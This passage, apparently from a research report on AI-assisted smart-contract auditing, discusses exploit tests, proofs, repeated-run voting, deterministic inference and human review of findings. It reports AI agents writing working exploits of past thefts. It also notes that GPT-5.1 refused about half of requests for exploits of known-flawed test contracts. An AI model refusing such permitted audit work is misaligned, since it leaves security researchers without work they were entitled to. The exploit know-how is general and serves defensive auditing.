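3. Forge or Kontrol runs the test. Forge uses actual values, often many random ones, which is concrete execution. Kontrol treats the inputs as unknowns and works through the possible paths, which is symbolic execution.

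The reentrancy template has two tests. The first checks that an ordinary deposit and withdrawal work. In the second, a hostile contract tries to withdraw twice, and the test passes if the transaction fails. If both tests pass, the contract is safe from that attack. If only the first passes, the contract is vulnerable. The tests should show that the reentrancy alarm about the `transfer` contract is false.

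The results are promising but limited. The researchers worked through examples of seven types of defect by hand, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the tests, some of which needed small corrections. They hadn't yet built the complete tool, so they have no figures for how many false alarms it removes or how many real flaws it misses. They also acknowledge that a test can rule out only the attack in its template, not every variation of it.

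The paper's own tests also show how easily a test can go wrong. In the printed reentrancy test, a command makes the hostile contract the caller, but only for the next call, which resets a counter. The deposit and withdrawal then seem to come from the test's own harmless address. That withdrawal should succeed, so by the paper's rule the safe contract would count as vulnerable. In the worked example for missing access checks, the test fails when the flaw is present, but according to a later passage, a pass indicates the flaw.

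### Feedback from failed attempts

A failed test can help a model write a better one. Gervais and Zhou's exploit-writing agent, A1, gets up to five attempts. After each one, it receives feedback on whether the attack made a profit, which calls the attack made and, if it failed, why.

In a replay of one theft from 2023, A1's first attempt failed because the caller lacked a permission. The second got around this, but no exchange would accept the resulting tokens. The third redeemed them through the project's own withdrawal function and made a profit of 2.36 ether. Across 36 past thefts, o3-pro succeeded in 13.9% of runs at the first attempt, 37.5% within two and 54.2% within five. A validation stage that allowed only one attempt would therefore reject many real flaws that more attempts would confirm.

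A1 guards against some false passes by banning Foundry's special commands and counting profit only after the attacker has bought back any tokens it used up. But it also starts the attacker with 100,000 ether and millions of dollars in other tokens, so an attack could pass with more money than a real thief could raise. A thief can borrow very large sums on the blockchain and repay them within the same transaction, but only as much as the lenders hold. The profit check also accepts tiny amounts. Five of the 26 thefts that A1 reproduced earned almost nothing, and Gervais and Zhou had to confirm by hand that these attacks were related to the real flaw.

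### Real flaws without an exploit

A rule that requires a working exploit discards any real flaw that a model finds but can't exploit. Peng and colleagues' results from March 2026 suggest that this could happen often. They tested five agents on 22 recent thefts, giving each agent six hours per theft and a copy of the blockchain from one block before the attack. An attempt succeeded only if its transactions made a net profit, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, gave up after repeated failures, or couldn't combine loans, approvals and trades into a working sequence.

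Yet the best agent had detected 13 of 20 flaws in the separate detection test. Four of the five agents took both tests with the same set-up and made 46 correct detections in total. A rule requiring each agent to exploit what it found would have discarded all 46 if the agents had done no better at exploiting flaws than they did in this test.

The test may exaggerate the loss because nobody told the agents where the flaw was, whereas an agent checking a finding already knows. In EVMbench's experiments, GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when it received a hint about the mechanism. The set-up probably mattered too, because weak models can't fully explain a score of zero when Xiao and colleagues' agents, a few months earlier, had successfully exploited contracts in more than half of the recent thefts they simulated.

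Stronger models have since done much better. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's models on 12 thefts that came to light after 1 January, too late for the models to have learned about them in training. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model tested to exploit all 12 in simulation. It had eight tries at each contract, and only the best counted. A model that succeeds on one try in four would succeed at least once in eight about 90% of the time, so the result doesn't show that a single try is reliable. The thefts also differ from Peng and colleagues' 22. But the research group Epoch AI also concludes, from benchmarks on ordinary software, that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit code.

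CyberChainBench comes closer to checking a finding, because it tells the agent which function is vulnerable and what type of flaw it has. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 captured on average 43.7% of the real attacker's profit across 200 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 captured 42.3%. On thefts that happened after its training data ended, Opus captured 38.8%. These figures aren't the share of flaws the models could exploit, because a partly successful attack earns partial credit. They still suggest that requiring a working exploit would discard many real findings if either model had to write it.

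A finding can be real even if a model fails to exploit it. Suppose an audit produces 100 findings, 30 of them real, and a model can exploit 60% of the real ones. It confirms 18, which leaves 12 real flaws among the 82 unconfirmed findings, or about one in seven. In *SmartPoC*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that confirmed 64 bugs from 545 audit findings. The other 481 may be false, or the tool may have been unable to write the right test.

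An attempt to produce an exploit can fail for reasons that have little to do with the flaw. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 directly for exploits of 104 small contracts with known flaws, the model refused 51% of the requests, including 23 of the 31 about reentrancy. With the same model, KASS got working exploits for 94% of these contracts. KASS missed one reentrancy flaw because the contract paid out only if some time had passed since the deposit, and the test deposited and withdrew at the same moment. Moving the test's clock forward by one second would have been enough.

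### Proof

A test tries particular attacks, while a proof can cover every possible input. Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most audits, but agents can now do much of that work. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits reviewed part of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. Miden's core library is written in Miden's own low-level language, which had almost no tools for reading or checking it.

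Over six months before the review, the firm's staff had agents build a code-navigation tool, a decompiler that makes the low-level instructions more readable, and a program that searches the code for errors. The agents also built a model of Miden's execution in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The tools helped the auditors find a value that the code accepted without checking, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work in Lean produced 95 proofs of correctness for a large part of the library.

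When a theorem rules out a flaw, its proof is far stronger evidence that the flaw is absent than a failed exploit is. But Baxevanis points out that such a proof covers a model of the system, and people only assume that the deployed code matches it. A mistake in the Lean model of Miden could leave all 95 proofs valid and some of the real code wrong. People also choose which theorems to prove, so a proof can't reveal that they left out an important property.

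### What a test can decide

Tests are best at exposing hallucinated findings. A test that calls an invented function won't compile, and one that relies on outdated arithmetic rules will fail if it uses the contract's own version of Solidity. OpenZeppelin recommends that benchmarks include a reproducible test for every finding they treat as real, which might have kept the four entries it disputes out of EVMbench. Tests can also confirm that an outsider can take money or call a function that the documentation reserves for the owner.

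A profit test can't confirm flaws that hurt users without enriching anyone, such as one that locks customers' money in a contract forever. Confirming these requires a different sign of failure, such as a withdrawal that should work but no longer does. Bugs that appear only after a particular series of valid steps are also difficult. Baxevanis finds that a single agent session is bad at these, and instead has agents suggest sequences for a conventional testing program to run. Almost all of CyberChainBench's cases take place within a single transaction, so we can learn little from its scores about attacks that unfold over days, such as those that manipulate a project's voting system.

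A test can't settle disputes about intended design. It could show that the savings contract rounds interest down, or that an administrator can take all the fees, but not whether either is a mistake. Even with Susan and colleagues' template for missing access checks, a person or a model must decide who should have access.

Rating severity also takes judgement. After a test passes, Baxevanis's team still asks whether a real attacker could reach the bug in a normal configuration, and how the cost of the attack compares with the damage. Cantina, which runs audit contests and is developing its own AI code analyser, also advises leaving severity to people. It treats a claim without a failing test as a lead rather than a finding, though it accepts an execution trace or a clear violation of a stated rule in place of a full exploit.

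Someone has to read every unproven lead that stays in a report. But a strict rule requiring a working exploit or a proof would have removed the rounding problem from Trail of Bits' 2021 report to Balancer.

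## What makes results steadier from one scan to the next?

Teams can make results steadier by auditing the same code several times and combining the reports, but a lot depends on how they combine them. Keeping every finding includes more real flaws and more false alarms. Keeping only the findings that appear in most runs removes false alarms, but also real flaws that are hard to spot. Teams can also keep the model version the same, record earlier decisions and leave the final verdict to a person.

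### Keeping every finding or taking a vote

Suppose an auditor scans the same code three times, and each run independently has a probability *p* of reporting a given finding. The union of the runs keeps every finding that appears at least once, so it includes this one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. A majority vote keeps only findings that appear at least twice, so it includes this one with probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>.

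| Finding | One run | Majority of three | Union of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly obvious flaw | 60% | 65% | 94% |
| Subtle flaw | 30% | 22% | 66% |
| False alarm | 20% | 10% | 49% |

The vote favors findings that come up often. This halves the false alarms but also makes subtle flaws less likely to appear in the report, because both come up rarely. Taking the union of the findings keeps the subtle flaws along with the false alarms.

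Suppose a project has 10 obvious flaws, 10 subtle ones and 50 places where the model might raise a false alarm, with the same probabilities. On average, the reports would look like this:

| Method | Real flaws reported, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Majority of three | 8.6 | 5.2 | 62% |
| Union of three | 15.9 | 24.4 | 40% |
| Union of three, then a filter | 13.5 | 5.6 | 71% |

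The last row assumes a filter that performs as well as Heimdallr's did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which removed about 77% of false findings and 15% of real ones. It leaves about as many false alarms as the vote but keeps five more real flaws, because a filter checks each finding instead of counting how often it appears. But a filter might do worse on findings that appear only occasionally, and it costs more to run.

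Voting doesn't make the list of real flaws much steadier in this example, either. Two single runs share 33% of the real flaws they find between them, compared with 37% for two three-run votes and 70% for two three-run unions. A majority vote over 15 runs would report each obvious flaw 79% of the time and each subtle one 5% of the time. Its results would be steadier, partly because it would almost always discard the subtle flaws.

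These figures depend on the runs being independent. Voting cannot remove a false alarm that the model raises every time, such as the nonexistent database flaw that all 25 Claude runs reported in Tal and colleagues' test. Voting also requires a reliable way to tell when two findings describe the same flaw. If three runs describe one real flaw in different words and the software fails to match them, it will count three findings with one vote each and discard them all.

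### Results from repeated runs and mixed models

Xue, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuttle*, tested an auditor called LucidScan three times on each of 13 projects, which had 114 known flaws of medium severity or above. Some of the researchers work for CertiK, which sells audits. LucidScan began as a simple three-step process. A second system, Shuttle, then revised the steps over eight rounds, using ten other projects and the same model. The paper's project-by-project results imply these totals:

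| Version | Flaws found by an average run | Flaws found by three runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 42 |
| Revised | 79 | 90 |

Extra runs helped both versions, but the revised one needed only one run to find most of what it could. The better instructions therefore made it both steadier and more thorough. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the extra runs added.

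The benefit of repeating a scan fell quickly when Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times. Three scans produced 76% of the different findings from all ten, and five produced 86%. A majority vote would probably have kept only about one of the four real vulnerabilities that the ten scans reported in total. Repeated scans couldn't find another 16 real vulnerabilities because the system's fixed rules never passed them to the agents.

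They also found a sign of stability that doesn't require another scan. Of the findings supported by several judgements within a single scan, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of those that rested on one judgement.

Different tools can find different flaws. In Mansouri's test on six Solidity projects, the typical agent found 10 of the 22 serious bugs (45%), while all the agents together found 16 (73%). Mansouri doesn't report how many false findings the combined list contained. Each agent ran only once, so some of the gain may have come from more runs rather than different agents.

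Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on wolfSSL, an encryption library whose developers disclosed 64 vulnerabilities after releasing the tested version. Their system found 33 with one model and 35 with two. Adding three other scanning tools raised the total to 43.

### LLMBugScanner's vote

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, tested voting among models on smart contracts. They fine-tuned five small open models on contracts with known flaws. Each model then listed the most severe flaws it found in a contract, giving the function and type of each flaw, and the system combined the lists by one of two voting methods. Weighted voting gave better models more influence. The other method gave each model one vote and broke ties in favour of the models that had done best on a separate set of contracts.

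The test used 108 contracts, each with one labelled flaw. With the tie-breaking vote, the system's top five answers included the correct function and type of flaw for 60% of the contracts. The best single fine-tuned model and weighted voting each reached 56%, so the vote gained only about four contracts. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, raising the best single model from 14% to 56%. The paper's claim of a 19-point improvement seems to compare the vote with a weaker model that scored 41%.

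The voting system sometimes discarded a correct answer because only a few models had given it, as expected from the arithmetic. Voting's main attraction is preventing false alarms on safe code, but the test can't measure how many it would prevent because every contract was vulnerable. Most of the labelled flaws were integer overflows, and the system did poorly on rarer types.

*Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) describes a cheaper variant that gives one small model five differently worded prompts and takes the majority answer. Because all five answers come from the same model, they are likely to share its blind spots.

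### Combining runs and then checking

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends auditing the same code several times, preferably with different models, because a second run can give completely different results. GitHub's security researchers scanned 40 repositories, mostly web applications, about twice each on average, and combined the runs without a vote. A model first suggested 1,003 possible problems. In a separate step with a fresh context, it examined each suggestion and marked 139 as vulnerabilities. Merging duplicates left 91, which people then checked.

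| Human verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Worth reporting | 19 |
| Real but too minor to report | 52 |
| False | 20 |

Only 22% of the findings were false, and the researchers considered none of those to be hallucinations. But the reviewers set aside four out of five findings. GitHub later added a step to filter out minor findings. It removed about half of them, but also marked as minor a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the team had reported.

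### Fixing the model and its settings

Most advice on controlling the process comes from practitioners' experience. Researchers have measured the overhead of deterministic inference, how well models can match findings by root cause and, in one small experiment, the value of recording where findings came from. The evidence for keeping a register of known issues comes only from reports by teams that use one, and the case for scanning only changed code rests mainly on arithmetic.

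A team can make results steadier by pinning the model, which means requesting one specific version instead of whichever one the provider currently offers, and by keeping the scaffold, prompts, tools and reasoning effort the same. If the findings then change while the code doesn't, the cause is probably chance. But a pinned model gets out of date. The typical agent's recall in Mansouri's test roughly doubled between June and autumn 2026, so a team that kept its June set-up would have had steadier results but missed many bugs that newer models could find.

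A sensible compromise is to pin the model version and test a new one before switching. GitHub's researchers keep model versions in a shared configuration, so they can change them across all their workflows at once. Peter Stöckli, one of the researchers, told Zorz (2026) in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that the team compares prompts and drops instructions that don't help, because newer models need less guidance.

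Xue and colleagues used a similar test to decide which changes to LucidScan to keep. They checked whether a change made LucidScan miss any flaw it had previously found in at least two of three runs. In one round, four changes together slightly raised the total number of hits, but LucidScan missed a critical flaw in all three runs that it had previously found in two. When they removed two of the changes, LucidScan found the flaw again.

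Some steps don't need a model. When GitHub asked a model to list the events that could trigger an automated workflow, the model sometimes left some out. GitHub moved this check into ordinary code and reported much more consistent results, though it gave no figures. In a contract audit, ordinary code could similarly list the functions that outsiders can call.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

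Deterministic inference makes a model give the same answer to the same request, however busy the server is. The strict definition in *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires runs with the same model, server configuration, prompt and random seed to produce exactly the same scores for the possible next tokens at every step.

Qin and colleagues tested special modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, intended to make results repeatable. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of four set-ups produced identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the standard modes of both programs.

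Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a server vary widely. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual method, which Thinking Machines Lab introduced, can reduce the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. The paper's alternative was 15–324% faster, but it works best when a server is handling many requests at once. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single deterministic request among 11 slowed the whole group by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% extra delay. These tests used different systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

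Deterministic inference would solve only part of the problem even if it were as fast as ordinary inference. If a model has a 30% chance of reporting a subtle flaw, a deterministic audit will either always report it or always miss it. To benefit from combining the findings of several runs, an auditor would have to vary the prompt or the random choices on purpose. At a 74% loss of speed, a deterministic run would also take about as much machine time as four ordinary runs, which together would probably find more.

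Deterministic inference is more useful for reproducing a particular finding later. But Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't hold if the hardware or software version changes, and customers of a commercial model can use deterministic inference only if the provider offers it.

Storing earlier answers is a cheaper way to get the same findings for unchanged code. LucidScan saves each step's output with a digital fingerprint of the inputs that produced it. In some comparisons, the researchers reused these outputs and reran only the steps that a change affected. An auditing service could do the same between scans.

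### Recording where findings came from

Baxevanis recommends keeping a provenance record of the model, prompt, code version and steps behind everything an agent produces, so that his team at the Ethereum Foundation can rerun a finding months later. The team also builds and runs the code in one fixed environment, so that a test gives the same result on every machine. These recommendations come from the team's experience, and he doesn't publish figures for them.

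Xue and colleagues ran a small experiment to test the value of such records. They asked two copies of an analyst agent to decide which changes to LucidScan to keep. They gave both copies the findings, scores and logs, but showed only one which steps had produced each finding.

| Round | Hits with all changes | Decision without the record | Decision with the record | Hits after the second decision |
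|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 122 | Reject all three | Keep two of three | 136 |
| Seventh | 154 | Accept all four | Keep two of four | 173 |

The record led to better decisions both times, but two decisions are weak evidence. Some of the gain in the seventh round may come from chance or differences in scoring, because the previous version scored 147 in one evaluation and 153 in another.

### Remembering what people have already decided

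Baxevanis's team checks every candidate against a list of issues it already knows about, has fixed or has rejected. He writes that without the list, the agents keep rediscovering the same closed issues. GitHub's researchers record why they dismissed an alert, and a model checks later alerts against those reasons. In one case, the model rejected an alert because the recorded reasons mentioned a custom permission check that it had missed. Neither team reports how many repeated false alarms this prevents.

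A register should identify a finding by its root cause, such as "`withdraw` sends money before it updates the balance", because line numbers and wording change between scans. Models seem good at matching findings by root cause. Xue and colleagues used one model to decide whether findings had the same root cause as known flaws, and a second model agreed in 58 of 60 sampled cases. They haven't yet checked the first model's decisions against those of human experts on a larger scale.

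Xue and colleagues also merged repeats before they entered LucidScan's findings in a public audit contest, and they checked the findings against the contest's scope and with a proof of concept. The organisers accepted 78 of 84 submissions (93%), which described 74 distinct issues. That acceptance rate is far higher than the precision of unfiltered audits, but 40 of the 74 issues were low-severity or informational. The researchers don't say how many findings they discarded first or how much each check contributed.

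A register can also hide a real flaw if the code changes. For example, a reviewer might dismiss the reentrancy finding in the savings contract because the contract has a lock, and a developer might later add the unlocked transfer function that makes the theft possible. The register should record the reason for each dismissal and the code it depends on, and reopen the finding if that code changes.

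### Scanning only what changed

Suppose a contract has 100 safe functions, and an auditor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each time it examines one. If it scanned the whole contract every night for 30 nights, it would raise about 30 false alarms. If developers changed the code four times that month and the auditor examined only the 16 functions affected each time, it would raise fewer than one on average.

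The 16 functions must include more than the ones the developers edited. In the savings contract, the new transfer function looks harmless on its own because the theft also needs the old withdrawal function. The auditor should therefore examine every function that calls the changed code, is called by it or uses the same stored data. This would still leave out other unchanged code where the auditor may have missed a flaw, so an occasional full scan is worthwhile, especially after a new model comes out.

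### The final decision

At the Ethereum Foundation, agents suggest findings, but a person decides which are real, which repeat a known issue, and what to disclose and when. Stöckli told Zorz that at GitHub, a researcher similarly checks every report before sending it, includes a proof of concept, and usually sends it from their own account so that developers have someone to ask. He says developers fix 95% of the flaws his team reports and believes this care contributes to the high rate, though the figure doesn't measure how much.

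People also make mistakes, as the SPECA team did when it checked its contest reports. Two reviewers may disagree about a finding, especially its severity, and neither team reports how often that happens. But if the reviewer records the verdict and the reason, no one has to settle the same question again after the next scan.
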